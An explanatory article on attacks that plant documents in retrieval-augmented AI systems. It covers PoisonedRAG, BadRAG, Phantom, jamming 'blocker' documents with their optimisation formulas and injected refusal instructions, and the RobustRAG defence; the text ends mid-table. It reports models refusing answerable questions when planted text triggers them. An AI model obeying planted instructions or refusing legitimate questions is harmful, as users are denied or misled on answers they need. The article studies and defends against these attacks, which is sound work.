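# How planted documents and tool results make AI systems refuse, or answer when they should not

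## How a system that answers from retrieved documents decides whether to answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model to use in its answer. The model can then answer questions about things its training data lacked, such as last week's news or a company's internal files. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists Microsoft's Bing Chat, Perplexity, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT search among the products that work this way.

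A system that answers from retrieved documents should decline a question when the documents do not contain the answer or when answering could cause harm. Outsiders can write some of these documents, which lets an attacker influence the decision by planting one where the system may retrieve it. A planted document can make the system refuse a question it would otherwise have answered, or answer confidently when it should have reported that the evidence was missing.

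### From question to reply

Before anyone asks a question, a neural network called an embedding model converts every document in the database into a list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. When a question Q arrives, the program converts it too, compares its vector with each document's, usually by the cosine of the angle between them, and keeps the k most similar documents. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024), which gave "jamming" attacks their name, sets k to 5 in most of its experiments. When the system searches the web instead, the search engine's top pages take the place of the k documents.

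The program then joins an instruction, the question and the k documents into one prompt. Xiang and colleagues write the reply as r = LLM(i ⊕ q ⊕ p₁ ⊕ … ⊕ pₖ), where i is the instruction, q is the question, each p is a retrieved passage, and ⊕ means putting one text after another. The model receives a single text written partly by the operator and partly by whoever wrote the documents.

In this basic design, the same text generation that would produce the answer also determines whether the system answers, with no separate component for that decision. The operator steers it with the instruction. Shafran and colleagues used one that tells the model to rely only on the supplied context and to reply "I don't know" if the context does not suffice. According to *GRACE* (2026), a paper on training models to decline better, most work on getting models to decline uses prompts like this or adds further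 processing steps, and such methods depend heavily on the model's existing ability to decline. Training can strengthen that ability, but *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, cites several studies in which models trained on examples of declining went on to refuse questions they should have answered.

### Where outsiders can write

Shafran and colleagues list web pages, reviews, social media, customer feedback and company network logs as places where an attacker's text can enter a database. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025), a paper on attacks that trigger a model's safety rules, adds Wikipedia edits, blog posts and help from insiders. Support tickets, shared files and tool results can also carry an attacker's text. When a system calls a tool, such as a web search or a query to a booking database, the returned text enters the prompt much as a document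 would, and a stranger may have written part of it.

A tenant might ask a search assistant whether the city has ever fined a certain landlord. The landlord cannot alter the city's records or the local newspaper, but he can publish one page on his own website.

If a tenant asks whether the city has fined a landlord and the city's register lists a fine, the assistant should answer "yes" and cite the register. The landlord's page cannot remove that entry, but it can be retrieved alongside it and carry text that leads the model to decline the question. If nothing the assistant can reach mentions a fine, it should say that it found no evidence either way, since the register may be offline or incomplete. A page on which the landlord advertises a spotless record may lead it to answer with a flat "no" instead.

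Something close to the case without records has happened. Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, wrote a page on his personal website that ranked him first among hot-dog-eating tech journalists, citing a championship that does not exist. He said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he wanted to find out how easily a person or business with something to gain could get ChatGPT and Google to spread a lie. According to eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool* (2026), the page took him 20 minutes, and the tools were repeating its claim in under 24 hours.

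Planted claims do not always succeed. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes researchers who posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools cite. Four tools picked it up within a week, but the researchers' posts on other topics mostly failed. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that when NPR and the rating company NewsGuard tested falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, popular chatbots mostly debunked them, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. A plausible explanation is that planted pages do best on topics nobody else has written about. State propaganda has to compete with plenty of other coverage, unlike an invented championship. If that is right, the landlord is more likely to succeed when no records exist than when the register contradicts him.

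### Reasons for refusing

A refusal is any response that declines to answer, whatever reason it gives. Shafran and colleagues consider three reasons that current models commonly give: the context does not contain enough information, the answer might encourage harm, or the answer might be false or misleading. A refusal based on missing, insufficient or unreliable evidence is an abstention, and one based on possible harm or a broken rule is a safety refusal. Many papers, including the survey by Wen and colleagues, use "abstention" for both. A refusal to pass on something false usually counts as an abstention because the problem is with the evidence, although models often phrase it as if a rule forbade them to answer.

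Evidence can be present and still be inadequate. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline to answer when they should, has six categories of defect: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false premise in the question, the wrong level of detail, and a request for opinion or prediction when the documents contain only facts. In the tenant's case, two records might give different amounts for the same fine, or the question might be about a building the landlord never owned.

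Wen and colleagues express the decision as a formula with three scores, each from 0 to 1: how answerable the question is, how confident the model is in its draft reply, and how well the question and reply agree with human values. The system refuses if any score is 0 and answers if all are 1. For anything in between, the designer chooses how to combine the scores. The scheme is idealised, and few real systems compute such scores explicitly, but it shows why causing a refusal can be easier than causing an answer. Someone who wants a refusal needs to lower only one score, whichever is easiest, while someone who wants an answer needs all three to be high. For a harmless question with no evidence behind it, getting an answer means making the evidence look sufficient, as the landlord's advertisement does.

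Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found some evidence that the reasons also overlap inside the model. They built 64 pairs of questions for each of three reasons to decline: an ambiguous question, missing knowledge and possible harm. The questions in a pair differ in one or two phrases, for example asking who wrote a real novel and who wrote an invented one. For each reason, they averaged the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) over the questions it should decline, and subtracted the average over those it should answer. The difference is a direction in the space of activations. Adding it in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, made the model decline more often, even on questions it should have answered, and subtracting it made the model decline less often. The direction for one reason also changed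 refusals for the others, while random directions had no effect. The experiments covered small models and questions without retrieved documents, so they only hint that changing how readily a RAG system refuses for one reason may also change how readily it refuses for another, and that the reason a model states may not reliably show what triggered the refusal.

### Why a forced refusal looks ordinary

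A forced refusal occurs when planted text causes a system to refuse a legitimate, answerable question. The user sees only a polite reply saying that the documents do not cover the matter or that the topic is sensitive. Shafran and colleagues say that an attacker might prefer this to a wrong answer partly because a refusal makes no claim about the subject that someone could check.

Systems also often refuse when nobody is attacking them. In the same experiments, small open models from 2023 and 2024 left between 7% and 51% of questions unanswered even with clean databases, depending on the model, the embedding and the dataset. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to say where *Sex and the City* takes place because the question triggered a filter for explicit content. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a broad test of how well models judge when to decline, found that performance ranged from near-perfect on one dataset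 to almost zero on another, and that larger models of the time were little better.

A rough calculation suggests that attackers cause few refusals. Suppose a system leaves 17 in 100 questions unanswered on its own, as Llama-2-7b did in one setting, and attackers target one question in a hundred, blocking 60% of the targeted questions that the system would have answered. Forced refusals then come to 0.01 × 0.83 × 0.60, or about 0.5% of all questions, compared with the 17% that the system would have refused anyway. Attackers therefore cause fewer than 3 in 100 refusals. The share is higher for questions that someone has a motive to suppress, but the user can't tell from the wording of a reply which kind of refusal it is.

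### Four outcomes, and how researchers count them

Leaving aside questions that a system should refuse as harmful, there are four possible outcomes:

| | The system answers | The system refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **The evidence supports an answer** (the register lists a fine) | An answer, which may still be wrong | A mistaken refusal; a forced refusal if planted text caused it |
| **The evidence supports no answer** (no record either way) | An unsupported answer; a suppressed abstention if planted text caused it | A correct abstention |

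One attack makes the system refuse a question it should answer, and the other makes it answer a question it should refuse. How much harm each error does depends on what the user will do with the reply.

It is harder to tell which row a question belongs in once an attacker has added to the evidence. If the register lists a fine and the landlord's page denies it, the retrieved documents contradict each other. *RefusalBench* treats contradictory facts as grounds for refusal. Under the rule in *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026), a question remains answerable as long as the documents include correct support, and the system should abstain only when they include none. The second rule is better for studying attacks, because under a strict contradiction rule the landlord could make any awkward question unanswerable by publishing a denial, and the refusal he wanted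 would count as correct. It makes more sense to judge answerability on the documents as they stood before the attacker added to them.

Xiang and colleagues point out that if the malicious passages are at least as numerous as the useful honest ones, even a careful human reader with no other information could not answer reliably, which limits what any system can do.

The attack success rate is the share of targeted questions on which an attack gets the result it aims at. For forced refusals, only questions that the system answered before the attack count. In the earlier example, the system leaves 17 of 100 questions unanswered without an attack. If an attack blocks 50 of the other 83, the success rate is 50/83, or 60%. Counting every refusal after the attack would give 67%, because it would include the 17 questions that were already unanswered. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang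 and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful only if the planted document is among the k retrieved documents and the model then refuses. A low rate can therefore mean that the retriever never fetched the document, in which case it is little evidence of how the model would have handled it.

False abstention means declining to answer a question that the evidence does answer, whether or not an attacker is involved. Its rate is the number of such refusals divided by the number of answerable questions. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, counts only questions that the model answers correctly when all the retrieved passages support the answer. This avoids penalizing a model for declining questions it could not have answered correctly anyway.

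The bottom row of the table uses the answer rate when the system should abstain, which is the number of answers given divided by the number of questions on which it should have abstained. Setiawan counts any answer as a failure here, even a true one, because the test is whether the model detects that its evidence is bad. This rate alone does not show that planted text caused the answers, since models sometimes answer without evidence anyway. He therefore asks the same model the same questions twice, once with the supporting passage missing and once with a passage altered to support a wrong answer. The difference between the two rates is the effect of the misleading passage.

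All of these figures depend on what counts as an answer. Models decline in so many different words that matching fixed phrases misses many refusals, so researchers usually ask another language model to judge. The judge in the experiments of Shafran and colleagues agreed with human labels on more than 90% of the hundred-odd replies they checked by hand. In one of its errors, it treated a reply that wrongly named Johann Sebastian Bach as the greatest English composer of the Baroque as a failure to answer. Evasive replies are even harder to classify. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) covers attacks that aim for "soft failures", replies that neither answer nor openly refuse, but a yes-or-no judge has to label each of these as one or the other. Small differences between success rates in different papers therefore mean little.

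### What attackers know and control

Published attacks differ widely in how much access to the target system they assume. Shafran and colleagues let the attacker question the target as often as needed and edit the planted document between queries. Li and colleagues rule out any contact with the target, so their attacker first tests planted text on a surrogate model that he can use freely. *DenialRAG* (2026), an attack that aims to produce a chosen wrong answer, also needs no access to the target. Defenders who want a guarantee assume a worst-case attacker, as Xiang and colleagues do.

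| Work | What the attacker plants | Access to the target | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafran and colleagues | One document, open to repeated editing | Unlimited questions; sees only the replies | The exact question, but not the model, the embedding or k |
| *Hoist with His Own Petard* | Texts meant to block many questions each | None to the model or the stored documents | The retriever, in one of two variants |
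| Li and colleagues | One document per question | None | The question |
| *DenialRAG* | One passage of at most 100 words | None | The question, the right answer and the wrong answer wanted |
| Xiang and colleagues | A limited number of the k passages, with any content at any rank | Full | Everything, including the defence |

Attacks are usually limited to one planted document, partly because more would be easier to notice. A single fake review, for example, is harder to spot than a burst of them from new accounts. On the open web, it is also hard to push several sites into the top results at once, which is why Xiang and colleagues concentrate on one bad passage among ten.

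The assumption that the attacker knows the exact question is more doubtful. Shafran and colleagues defend it for systems that fill in standard questionnaires or work from a fixed set of phrasings, which might well include a tenant-screening service. That defense does not cover a tenant typing into a search box. The landlord can guess that people will ask about fines, and if the assistant is public he can test as many phrasings as he likes, but he has to write a page that works for wordings he has never seen.

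## 2024: the first attacks through planted documents

A planted document changes a reply only if the retriever selects it and it then affects what the model writes. Earlier attacks mostly achieved only one of these steps. In February 2024, *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) combined them in an attack designed to produce wrong answers chosen by the attacker. Attacks designed to cause refusals followed within four months. The papers differ most in whether they assume the attacker knows the exact question, has a copy of the retriever, or can test the planted document on the target an unlimited number of times.

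### A planted text in two parts

The attacker in *PoisonedRAG* picks M questions and a wrong answer for each. He cannot see the database or send questions to the model. He wants as many of the questions as possible to get his answers, which Zou and colleagues write as maximising

(1/M) · Σᵢ 1[ LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ ]

Here D is the original database, Γ is the set of planted texts, E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ) is the set of k documents that the retriever picks for question Qᵢ, and Rᵢ is the wrong answer. The expression 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An attacker without access to the model cannot solve this directly, so the paper replaces it with two conditions on each planted text. The retriever must pick the text for the question (the retrieval condition), and the model must give the wrong answer when given only that text (the generation condition).

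The two conditions can conflict. A copy of the target question is very likely to be retrieved because it matches the question exactly, but it contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore split the planted text into two parts, P = S ⊕ I, using S to get the text retrieved and I to produce the wrong answer. They had GPT-4 write about 30 words supporting the wrong answer for I, and try again until a model that read only this passage gave that answer. This took between one and three attempts on average. For S, they used the target question word for word. An attacker with a copy of the retriever can also tune S to score higher, but this helped little.

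The landlord from the earlier example would write the tenant's question on his page and follow it with two sentences about his clean inspection record. The passage would look like an FAQ entry.

In the main experiments, the system retrieved five documents and the attacker planted five texts per question, enough to fill the model's whole context. On Natural Questions (NQ), a standard test set with a database of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, Google's PaLM 2 gave the chosen wrong answer to 97% of 100 questions. The rate was 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO, two other test sets. The attack worked less often when the planted text had only one of its two parts. On NQ, the question alone produced the wrong answer 3% of the time. The GPT-4 passage alone did so 69% of the time, because the retriever missed about half of those passages. A planted instruction telling the model what to answer worked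 62% of the time.

These rates somewhat overstate the attack's success. The NQ rate includes the 30% of questions that the system already got wrong without planted texts. The automatic check also counted any reply containing the wrong answer's words as a success. For example, one planted text claimed that in an alternate universe, John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*. GPT-4 repeated this but added that Andrew Lloyd Webber wrote it in reality, and the reply still counted. When the researchers read the replies themselves, they put GPT-4's success rate on NQ at 92%, compared with 97% from the automatic check.

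A later paper, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), objects that the method works only when the planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. Zou and colleagues had measured something close to this by varying how many of the five retrieved texts were planted:

| Planted texts among the five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
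| NQ | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 54% | 64% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO | 44% | 65% | 84% | 93% | 99% |

The number of planted texts clearly matters, but a single one can beat correct documents that it does not outnumber, though it often fails. Even if the single planted text on NQ succeeded on all 30 questions in 100 that the system already got wrong, at least 18 more successes came on questions the system used to get right, where it presumably had at least one correct document.

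The prompt in these experiments included an instruction to say "I don't know" if the model could not find the answer. The planted texts always gave the model something that looked like an answer, so that option became irrelevant. But the database usually does hold the answers to the questions used, so the results measure how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of a right one, not how often it gave a wrong answer instead of saying "I don't know".

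### Refusals set off by a word or a topic

A text planted for one question usually still works when the user rewords that question, but it doesn't cover different questions. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword each NQ question five times, and the texts they had written for the original wording still produced the wrong answer 87% of the time, because a reworded question keeps most of its meaning. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) therefore overstate the limitation in *BadRAG* when they argue that such a text fails as soon as the user phrases the question differently. However, a landlord who wants to suppress every awkward question about himself would have to think of them all and plant texts for each.

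*BadRAG* and *Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) solved this by tying the planted text to a trigger, a word or topic that appears in many questions. The landlord's trigger would be his own name. In both papers, the attacker has a copy of the retriever and can use it to calculate how similar any text is to any question. This is plausible for a system built on a popular open retriever.

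Chaudhari and colleagues planted a single document. One part of it attracts the retriever, another weakens the model's training against following harmful commands, and the last is a command. To build the retriever part, they took n ordinary questions q₁ … qₙ, added the trigger t to each, and searched for text p that made this quantity as small as possible:

L = (1/n) · Σᵢ [ sim(p, qᵢ) − sim(p, qᵢ ⊕ t) ]

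The function sim compares the vectors of two texts. L is low when p resembles the questions with the trigger much more than the same questions without it. For instance, if the average similarity were 0.8 with the trigger and 0.3 without it, L would be −0.5. The search replaced one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using the retriever's gradients to estimate which replacement would lower L most. The retriever never picked a document that simply repeated the trigger word.

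Chaudhari and colleagues at first assume that the attacker also has a copy of the model, which is needed to build the middle part. Refusals did not require that part. A plain command to say that they did not know was enough to make all four small models tested refuse. Making two of these models express hatred of a brand or a celebrity took extra optimisation. The researchers suggest that refusal is easier because systems of this kind already tend to hold back when they are unsure.

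With the triggers "iphone", "netflix" and "spotify", and 25 questions for each, the models refused 67% to 100% of the time when the retriever had fetched the planted document. The retriever missed the document for at most 9% of questions. However, the same models often refused without any attack, and the paper does not exclude those questions from its refusal rates. Gemma-7B refused 57% of the Spotify questions on a clean database and 67% after the attack. If it still refused everything it had refused before, the attack blocked only about 22% of the questions it used to answer. For Vicuna-7B with the same trigger, refusals rose from 16% to 100%, so the attack blocked every question it used to answer.

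Xue and colleagues used topics instead of single words. Their example is American Republican politics, which they represented by a list of terms such as politicians' names and slogans. Each planted passage p was tuned to minimise

L = −log [ exp(qₜ·p) / ( exp(qₜ·p) + Σᵢ exp(qᵢ·p) ) ]

where qₜ is the vector of a question containing a trigger term, the qᵢ are vectors of ordinary questions, and the dot product measures similarity. The fraction approaches 1 when the passage is far closer to the triggered question than to all the others. One passage per term would have required too many passages, so they grouped passages with similar vectors and tuned one replacement for each group. Ten merged passages reached 98% of the triggered questions. Without merging, 200 passages reached about 72%.

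That figure depends heavily on the retriever. With Contriever, a planted passage ranked first for 98% of triggered NQ questions. With DPR, another open retriever, one ranked first for 14% and appeared in the top ten for only 17%. The ten planted passages made up 0.04% of the corpus, which implies a corpus of about 25,000 passages, roughly a hundredth the size of the NQ database in *PoisonedRAG*.

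*BadRAG* was influential because of the content of its planted passages. They described everything in the context as private information, relying on the model's safety training to cause a refusal instead of ordering one. GPT-4 refused 72% to 75% of triggered questions, depending on the dataset, and Claude 3 Opus refused at least 98%. With clean databases, both refused almost none. Xue and colleagues attribute the gap between the two models to Claude's stronger safety training, but this is a guess, since they tested only three models.

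For comparison, the researchers tried a passage that told GPT-4 to ignore all context, and it refused only 2.4% of the time. This result does not support their conclusion that instructions are a weak way to cause refusals, because a model that ignores the context can still answer from memory, and GPT-4 answered 89% of these questions correctly. In *Phantom*, where the command specified the refusal to give, small models mostly obeyed.

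Quantity mattered as well. When Shafran and colleagues tried a *BadRAG*-style privacy claim in a single document, they found it completely ineffective.

### Jamming with one blocker document

Their own attack, jamming, assumes that the attacker has no copy of the retriever and can plant only one document. When the system retrieves five documents, the planted blocker must make the model refuse despite the four legitimate ones. However, the attacker knows the exact question and can run unlimited tests on the target. Shafran and colleagues presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, a year after the first version.

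As in *PoisonedRAG*, the blocker has two parts, and the retriever part is a copy of the question. This got the blocker retrieved in more than 97% of cases. The blocker was the top result 82% of the time on NQ and half of the time on MS-MARCO, which draws on web pages. No blocker was retrieved for any other test question.

The second part has to cause the refusal. The researchers set three target refusals, one for each reason described earlier: missing information, possible harm and a false answer. They then compared three ways of writing text to produce these refusals.

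The first method was prompt injection, a direct instruction to disregard the other documents and reply with the target refusal. It takes no computation. The second method followed *PoisonedRAG*. GPT-4 Turbo received the question and the target refusal, and had up to ten attempts to write a passage of about 30 words that should lead to that refusal. It mostly wrote that the facts were unclear or undisclosed. The third method was an automatic search, which needs neither an instruction nor a model to write the text.

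### How the search finds a blocker

The search begins with the question followed by 50 exclamation marks, each of them one token. It then repeats four steps:

1. Choose one of the 50 positions at random.
2. Draw 32 random tokens and make 32 variants of the text, each with one of these tokens in the chosen position.
3. Put each variant into the database in turn, ask the target question, and record the reply.
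4. Keep the variant whose reply is most similar to the target refusal, or keep the old text if no variant does better.

In symbols, if C₀ is the current text, C₁ to C₃₂ are the variants, and A_b is the system's reply when the database contains C_b, the search keeps the text with index

b* = argmax_b cos( Ê(A_b), Ê(R) ), for b from 0 to 32

R is the target refusal, and Ê is the attacker's own embedding model, which may differ from the one in the target system. The cosine is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 when they point the same way. The method is called hill climbing because each step raises the score or leaves it unchanged.

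The score helps because it can reflect partial progress. A confident answer and a hesitant one may both count as answers, but the hesitant one tends to be closer to a refusal, so the search can build on whatever caused the hesitation. The score is still only a rough guide, and no threshold separated jammed questions from the rest. When asked how many seasons the television series *Goliath* has, Llama-2-7b produced a long apology saying that the context did not mention the number. This was a successful jam, but the apology scored only 0.34 for similarity to the target refusal and 0.78 for similarity to the system's answer before the attack, because the apology and that answer discuss the same programme.

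The search stops after 1,000 rounds, after 100 rounds without a change, or as soon as the reply contains "I don't know". It took 160 rounds on average. With one of the smaller models, each round took about eight seconds on two graphics processors, so a blocker took roughly 20 minutes. In 50-token blockers, the search never changed 78% of the exclamation marks.

The search would be much slower outside a laboratory. At 32 variants a round, 160 rounds would take about 5,100 edits to the planted document, and as many questions to the target, to block one question. If the target took an hour to index each edit, finding a single blocker would take about seven months. The search is more useful as evidence that such documents exist than as a way for the landlord to find one.

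### How often the three methods worked

Shafran and colleagues tested six open models with two embedding models, using 100 questions from NQ and 100 from MS-MARCO. Across these settings and the three target refusals, documents made by the search jammed between 28% and 73% of the questions that the system had answered before. Passages written by GPT-4 Turbo jammed between 1% and 53%. Results for instructions varied most, from under 10% for Mistral to 90% for three of the other models.

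The table shows the results for NQ with the Contriever embedding. Each cell lists the success rates in per cent for the three target refusals in this order: missing information, possible harm, false answer.

| Model | Search | Instruction | Text by GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 61 / 68 / 67 | 87 / 80 / 38 | 47 / 32 / 30 |
| Llama-2-13b | 60 / 56 / 52 | 87 / 61 / 61 | 47 / 25 / 32 |
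| Llama-3.1-8b | 67 / 73 / 63 | 73 / 47 / 55 | 53 / 33 / 39 |
| Vicuna-7b | 45 / 51 / 50 | 77 / 82 / 22 | 28 / 19 / 18 |
| Vicuna-13b | 50 / 42 / 46 | 86 / 50 / 50 | 20 / 11 / 8 |
| Mistral-7b | 34 / 45 / 35 | 82 / 21 / 23 | 29 / 19 / 15 |

An instruction to say that information is missing worked more often than the search on every model here, by 29 percentage points on average. Models were less likely to follow an instruction to cite harm or falsehood, and for a false answer the search did better on average. An attacker who only wants to stop the model from answering would choose the instruction, unless the target has some protection against instructions in documents. The main reason to use the search is that the text it produces contains no instructions.

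The search succeeds about equally often for all three target refusals, but that does not mean the attacker can choose the reason a user sees. The search ends whenever the reply includes "I don't know", even if the target is a refusal about harm, and any refusal counts toward the success rate.

GPT-4 Turbo's passages did worst partly because the model sometimes refused to write them. For example, it declined to write a blocker for a question about why France helped the United States in its war of independence. When the researchers tried Claude 3 Opus in its place, the success rate halved. For a question about where a film was shot, Claude wrote an ordinary summary of the film, and the system answered as usual. A passage claiming that the facts are unclear also offers no rival answer, so it gives a model little reason to withhold an answer found in one of the four genuine documents.

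On Llama-2-7b, part of the attack's effect did not depend on the optimised text. A blocker made of the question and 50 unoptimised exclamation marks jammed 22% to 24% of questions, about a third of the full attack's success rate. Removing one genuine document and planting nothing jammed 10%. Llama-2-7b therefore seems to have refused easily after almost any disturbance. Neither change had any effect on Vicuna-7b, so the attack's success on that model came entirely from the optimised text.

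Adding more blockers made the attack less successful. With two or three per question, the success rate fell from 66% to about 45% on Llama-2-7b, and from 39% to between 21% and 24% on Vicuna-7b. The search tunes each blocker separately for a context with no other planted documents, and a second blocker changes that context. In *PoisonedRAG*, by contrast, each added text made wrong answers more likely, since all of the texts supported the same claim.

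The choice of search algorithm mattered less. In a test of 20 questions with Llama-2-7b, hill climbing jammed 30% to 45% of them. A genetic algorithm from research on jailbreaking (getting models to break their own safety rules) jammed 35% to 55% once the researchers added the question to its texts. Reading the model's internal probabilities gave the genetic algorithm no clear advantage. With only 20 questions, each one accounts for five percentage points, so these differences mean little.

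### Transfer to other models

An attacker who cannot test a document on the target would have to build it on a surrogate model, and it would then have to work on the target too. Blockers from the search mostly failed to transfer in this way. Among the six open models, a blocker built for one model jammed another on at most 19% of the questions that both had answered. On eight larger or commercial models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the highest rate was 13%, and many were below 5%.

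Some of this may not be transfer. The small Llama 3.1 had the highest rates as a target, between 13% and 19% whichever model the blocker came from, but it may have been reacting to the strangeness of the document. On a clean database it already left 41 of the 100 questions unanswered, about twice as many as the other models. Shafran and colleagues did not test random tokens on it. On the three other models where they did, random tokens jammed 3% to 15% of questions.

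The poor transfer is consistent with how the search works. It tries random tokens until one particular model, reading the planted text alongside four particular documents, refuses to answer. The resulting text has no meaning that would carry over to another model. The researchers add that the attacker here writes only one of the five documents, whereas in a jailbreak the attacker usually writes most of the input.

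A search aimed directly at larger models also had some success. In a trial with ten questions per model, it jammed three on GPT-4o mini, one on GPT-4o and three on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The researchers call their evidence on larger models inconclusive. They suggest that the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was easier to jam than the 70-billion version because it had more safety training, but most of the jamming rates they compare are between 0% and 7%, a difference of a few questions.

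### Jamming and safety rankings

Models score higher on safety tests when they refuse to give answers that might be harmful, and jamming exploits that readiness to refuse. A model could therefore score higher on safety while becoming easier to silence. Shafran and colleagues conclude that resistance to jamming is a safety property that tests should measure separately.

Their main evidence is a comparison with DecodingTrust, a public ranking that scores models on toxicity, privacy, robustness and other qualities. Llama-2-7b was the easiest of the three 7-billion-parameter models to jam, and DecodingTrust ranked it as the least toxic and the most trustworthy overall. Vicuna-7b and Mistral had similar toxicity scores and were about equally hard to jam. The researchers left out the 13-billion-parameter models because DecodingTrust had ranked compressed versions of them. The Mistral variant in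 the ranking also differed from the one they had attacked.

A match at the top of a list of three would occur by chance one time in three, so this comparison alone shows little. The orders the paper reports from other benchmarks suggest a correlation with its results, although it describes them as uncorrelated. ALERT ranks Llama-2-7b as the safest, then Vicuna-7b, then Mistral, which is also their order from easiest to hardest to jam. SALAD-Bench puts the two Llama 2 models first, then Llama 3, Mistral and the two Vicunas. If one treats models of the same family as tied, the rank correlation between this order and the paper's order of vulnerability is about 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. It is about 0.71 if one orders the models by their average success rate instead. Only SafetyBench suggests the opposite relationship, because in some of its tests it rates Llama-2-7b as less safe than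 the Vicunas.

The models that score as safer on most benchmarks were easier to jam, and the pattern was somewhat more consistent than the researchers say. But six models from three families is a very small sample. The Llama models differ from Vicuna and Mistral in their data, training and much else, and any of these differences could explain the result.

The other results also suggest that safety training is not the whole explanation. If training to avoid harm made Llama-2-7b vulnerable, blockers aimed at a refusal about harm should have done much better than those aimed at a refusal about missing information. Averaged over the four combinations of dataset and embedding, the first kind succeeded 67% of the time and the second 61%, compared with 48% and 46% for Vicuna-7b. Llama-2-7b also stopped answering some questions when the system retrieved one fewer document, which has nothing to do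 with harm. Yet on clean databases it refused about as often as the other two models. It seems to have been close to refusing many of the questions it answered, so that any small disturbance could make it refuse.

A better test would train copies of one model with different amounts of safety data and run the jamming attack on each. Jamming would be worth measuring separately whatever the result, because none of the rankings tested whether an outsider could stop a model from answering, and an operator could not judge that risk from a high score on any of them.

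### How the early methods fare on newer models

All these results come from models that have since been replaced, and newer models resist jamming better. When Li and colleagues repeated the search attack in 2026, it caused refusals on 64% of NQ questions with Llama-3-8B but 22% with GPT-5.2, and 5% once a filter for injected instructions was added.

Fluent false text has kept more of its effect across models than random tokens have. In the same experiments, planted text in the style of *PoisonedRAG* caused refusals on 46% of questions with Llama-3-8B and 43% with GPT-5.2. How often an attack produces wrong answers depends on both the attack and the model. *DenialRAG* compares five single-document attacks on eight models and reports that no attack was strongest on all of them, and that some weakened more than others from one group of models to the next.

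## 2024 and 2025: combining separate answers so that a few documents cannot decide the result

In the attacks described so far, the model read the planted text and the genuine documents in one prompt, so a single passage could change how it used all the others. RobustRAG, the defence that Xiang and colleagues proposed in 2024, prevents this by having the model read the documents separately and combining its answers with a fixed rule. A planted document can corrupt only the answer drawn from it, whatever it contains. This approach, called isolate-then-aggregate, makes it possible to prove for some questions that no planted text could have changed the result.

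### One answer from each group

RobustRAG splits the k retrieved passages into m = ⌈k/ω⌉ groups of up to ω consecutively ranked passages. In most of the experiments k is 10 and ω is 1, so every passage is its own group. The model answers the question once per group and replies "I don't know" if the group contains nothing relevant. The system drops those replies and combines the rest. Each passage belongs to only one group, so k′ planted passages can corrupt at most k′ answers. If a blocker document read alone makes the model say "I don't know", the system drops that reply too.

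### Voting, and how a proof works

For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a majority vote. Suppose the tenant's question about the landlord has the options "yes" and "no", and one of the ten retrieved passages is the landlord's page. Of the nine honest passages, five lead to "yes", two to "no" and two to "I don't know", so "yes" leads by 3. The landlord's page can add one vote to "no", which makes the result 5 to 3. In general, the winner is safe if its lead among the honest passages is greater than k′.

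This argument is a certificate, meaning that it covers every text the landlord could write, whereas a test against known attacks shows only that those attacks failed. The certificate holds even if he knows the model, the question and the defence, because each page he writes can only add a vote for "yes", a vote for "no" or no vote.

To compute certificates, the researchers take test questions with known answers and clean search results. Each planted passage pushes the lowest-ranked honest one out of the top ten, so the calculation uses only the top k − k′ honest passages. They then list every final reply the attacker could cause, score each against the known answer and keep the lowest score, τ. For short questions τ is 1 or 0, and its average over the test set is the certified accuracy. In the example, τ is 1 if "yes" is correct, but it would be 0 if "yes" were wrong or led by only one vote.

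The calculation requires clean passages and the right answer, so it measures how well a defence works on a test set, but the tenant can't use it to check whether the reply on her screen is protected.

### Counting keywords

A simple vote fails when the model writes freely, because "2021" and "The fine dates from 2021" are different strings. RobustRAG has two ways around this. One is to extract the informative words and phrases from each answer, mainly nouns, names, numbers and adjectives, and count how many answers contain each. Repeating a word within one answer does not raise its count. The system keeps the keywords whose count is at least

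μ = min(αn, β)

where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know", and α and β are settings. The model then receives the question and the surviving keywords, without any documents, and writes the final answer. In the short-answer experiments α was 0.2 and β was 3. With ten passages αn is never more than 2, so β made no difference there.

The certificate sorts the keywords into three classes. Suppose the tenant asks what year the city fined the landlord. Of the nine honest passages, five give 2021, one gives 2019, one gives 2023 and two give no answer. If the landlord's page also gives an answer, n is 8 and the threshold is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6.

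| Count among honest answers | Keywords in the example | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 or more | 2021 (five answers) | Nothing; the keyword always survives, because he cannot lower a count |
| From 0.6 to just under 1.6 | 2019 and 2023 (one answer each) | Decide; a mention on his page lifts the count to 2 |
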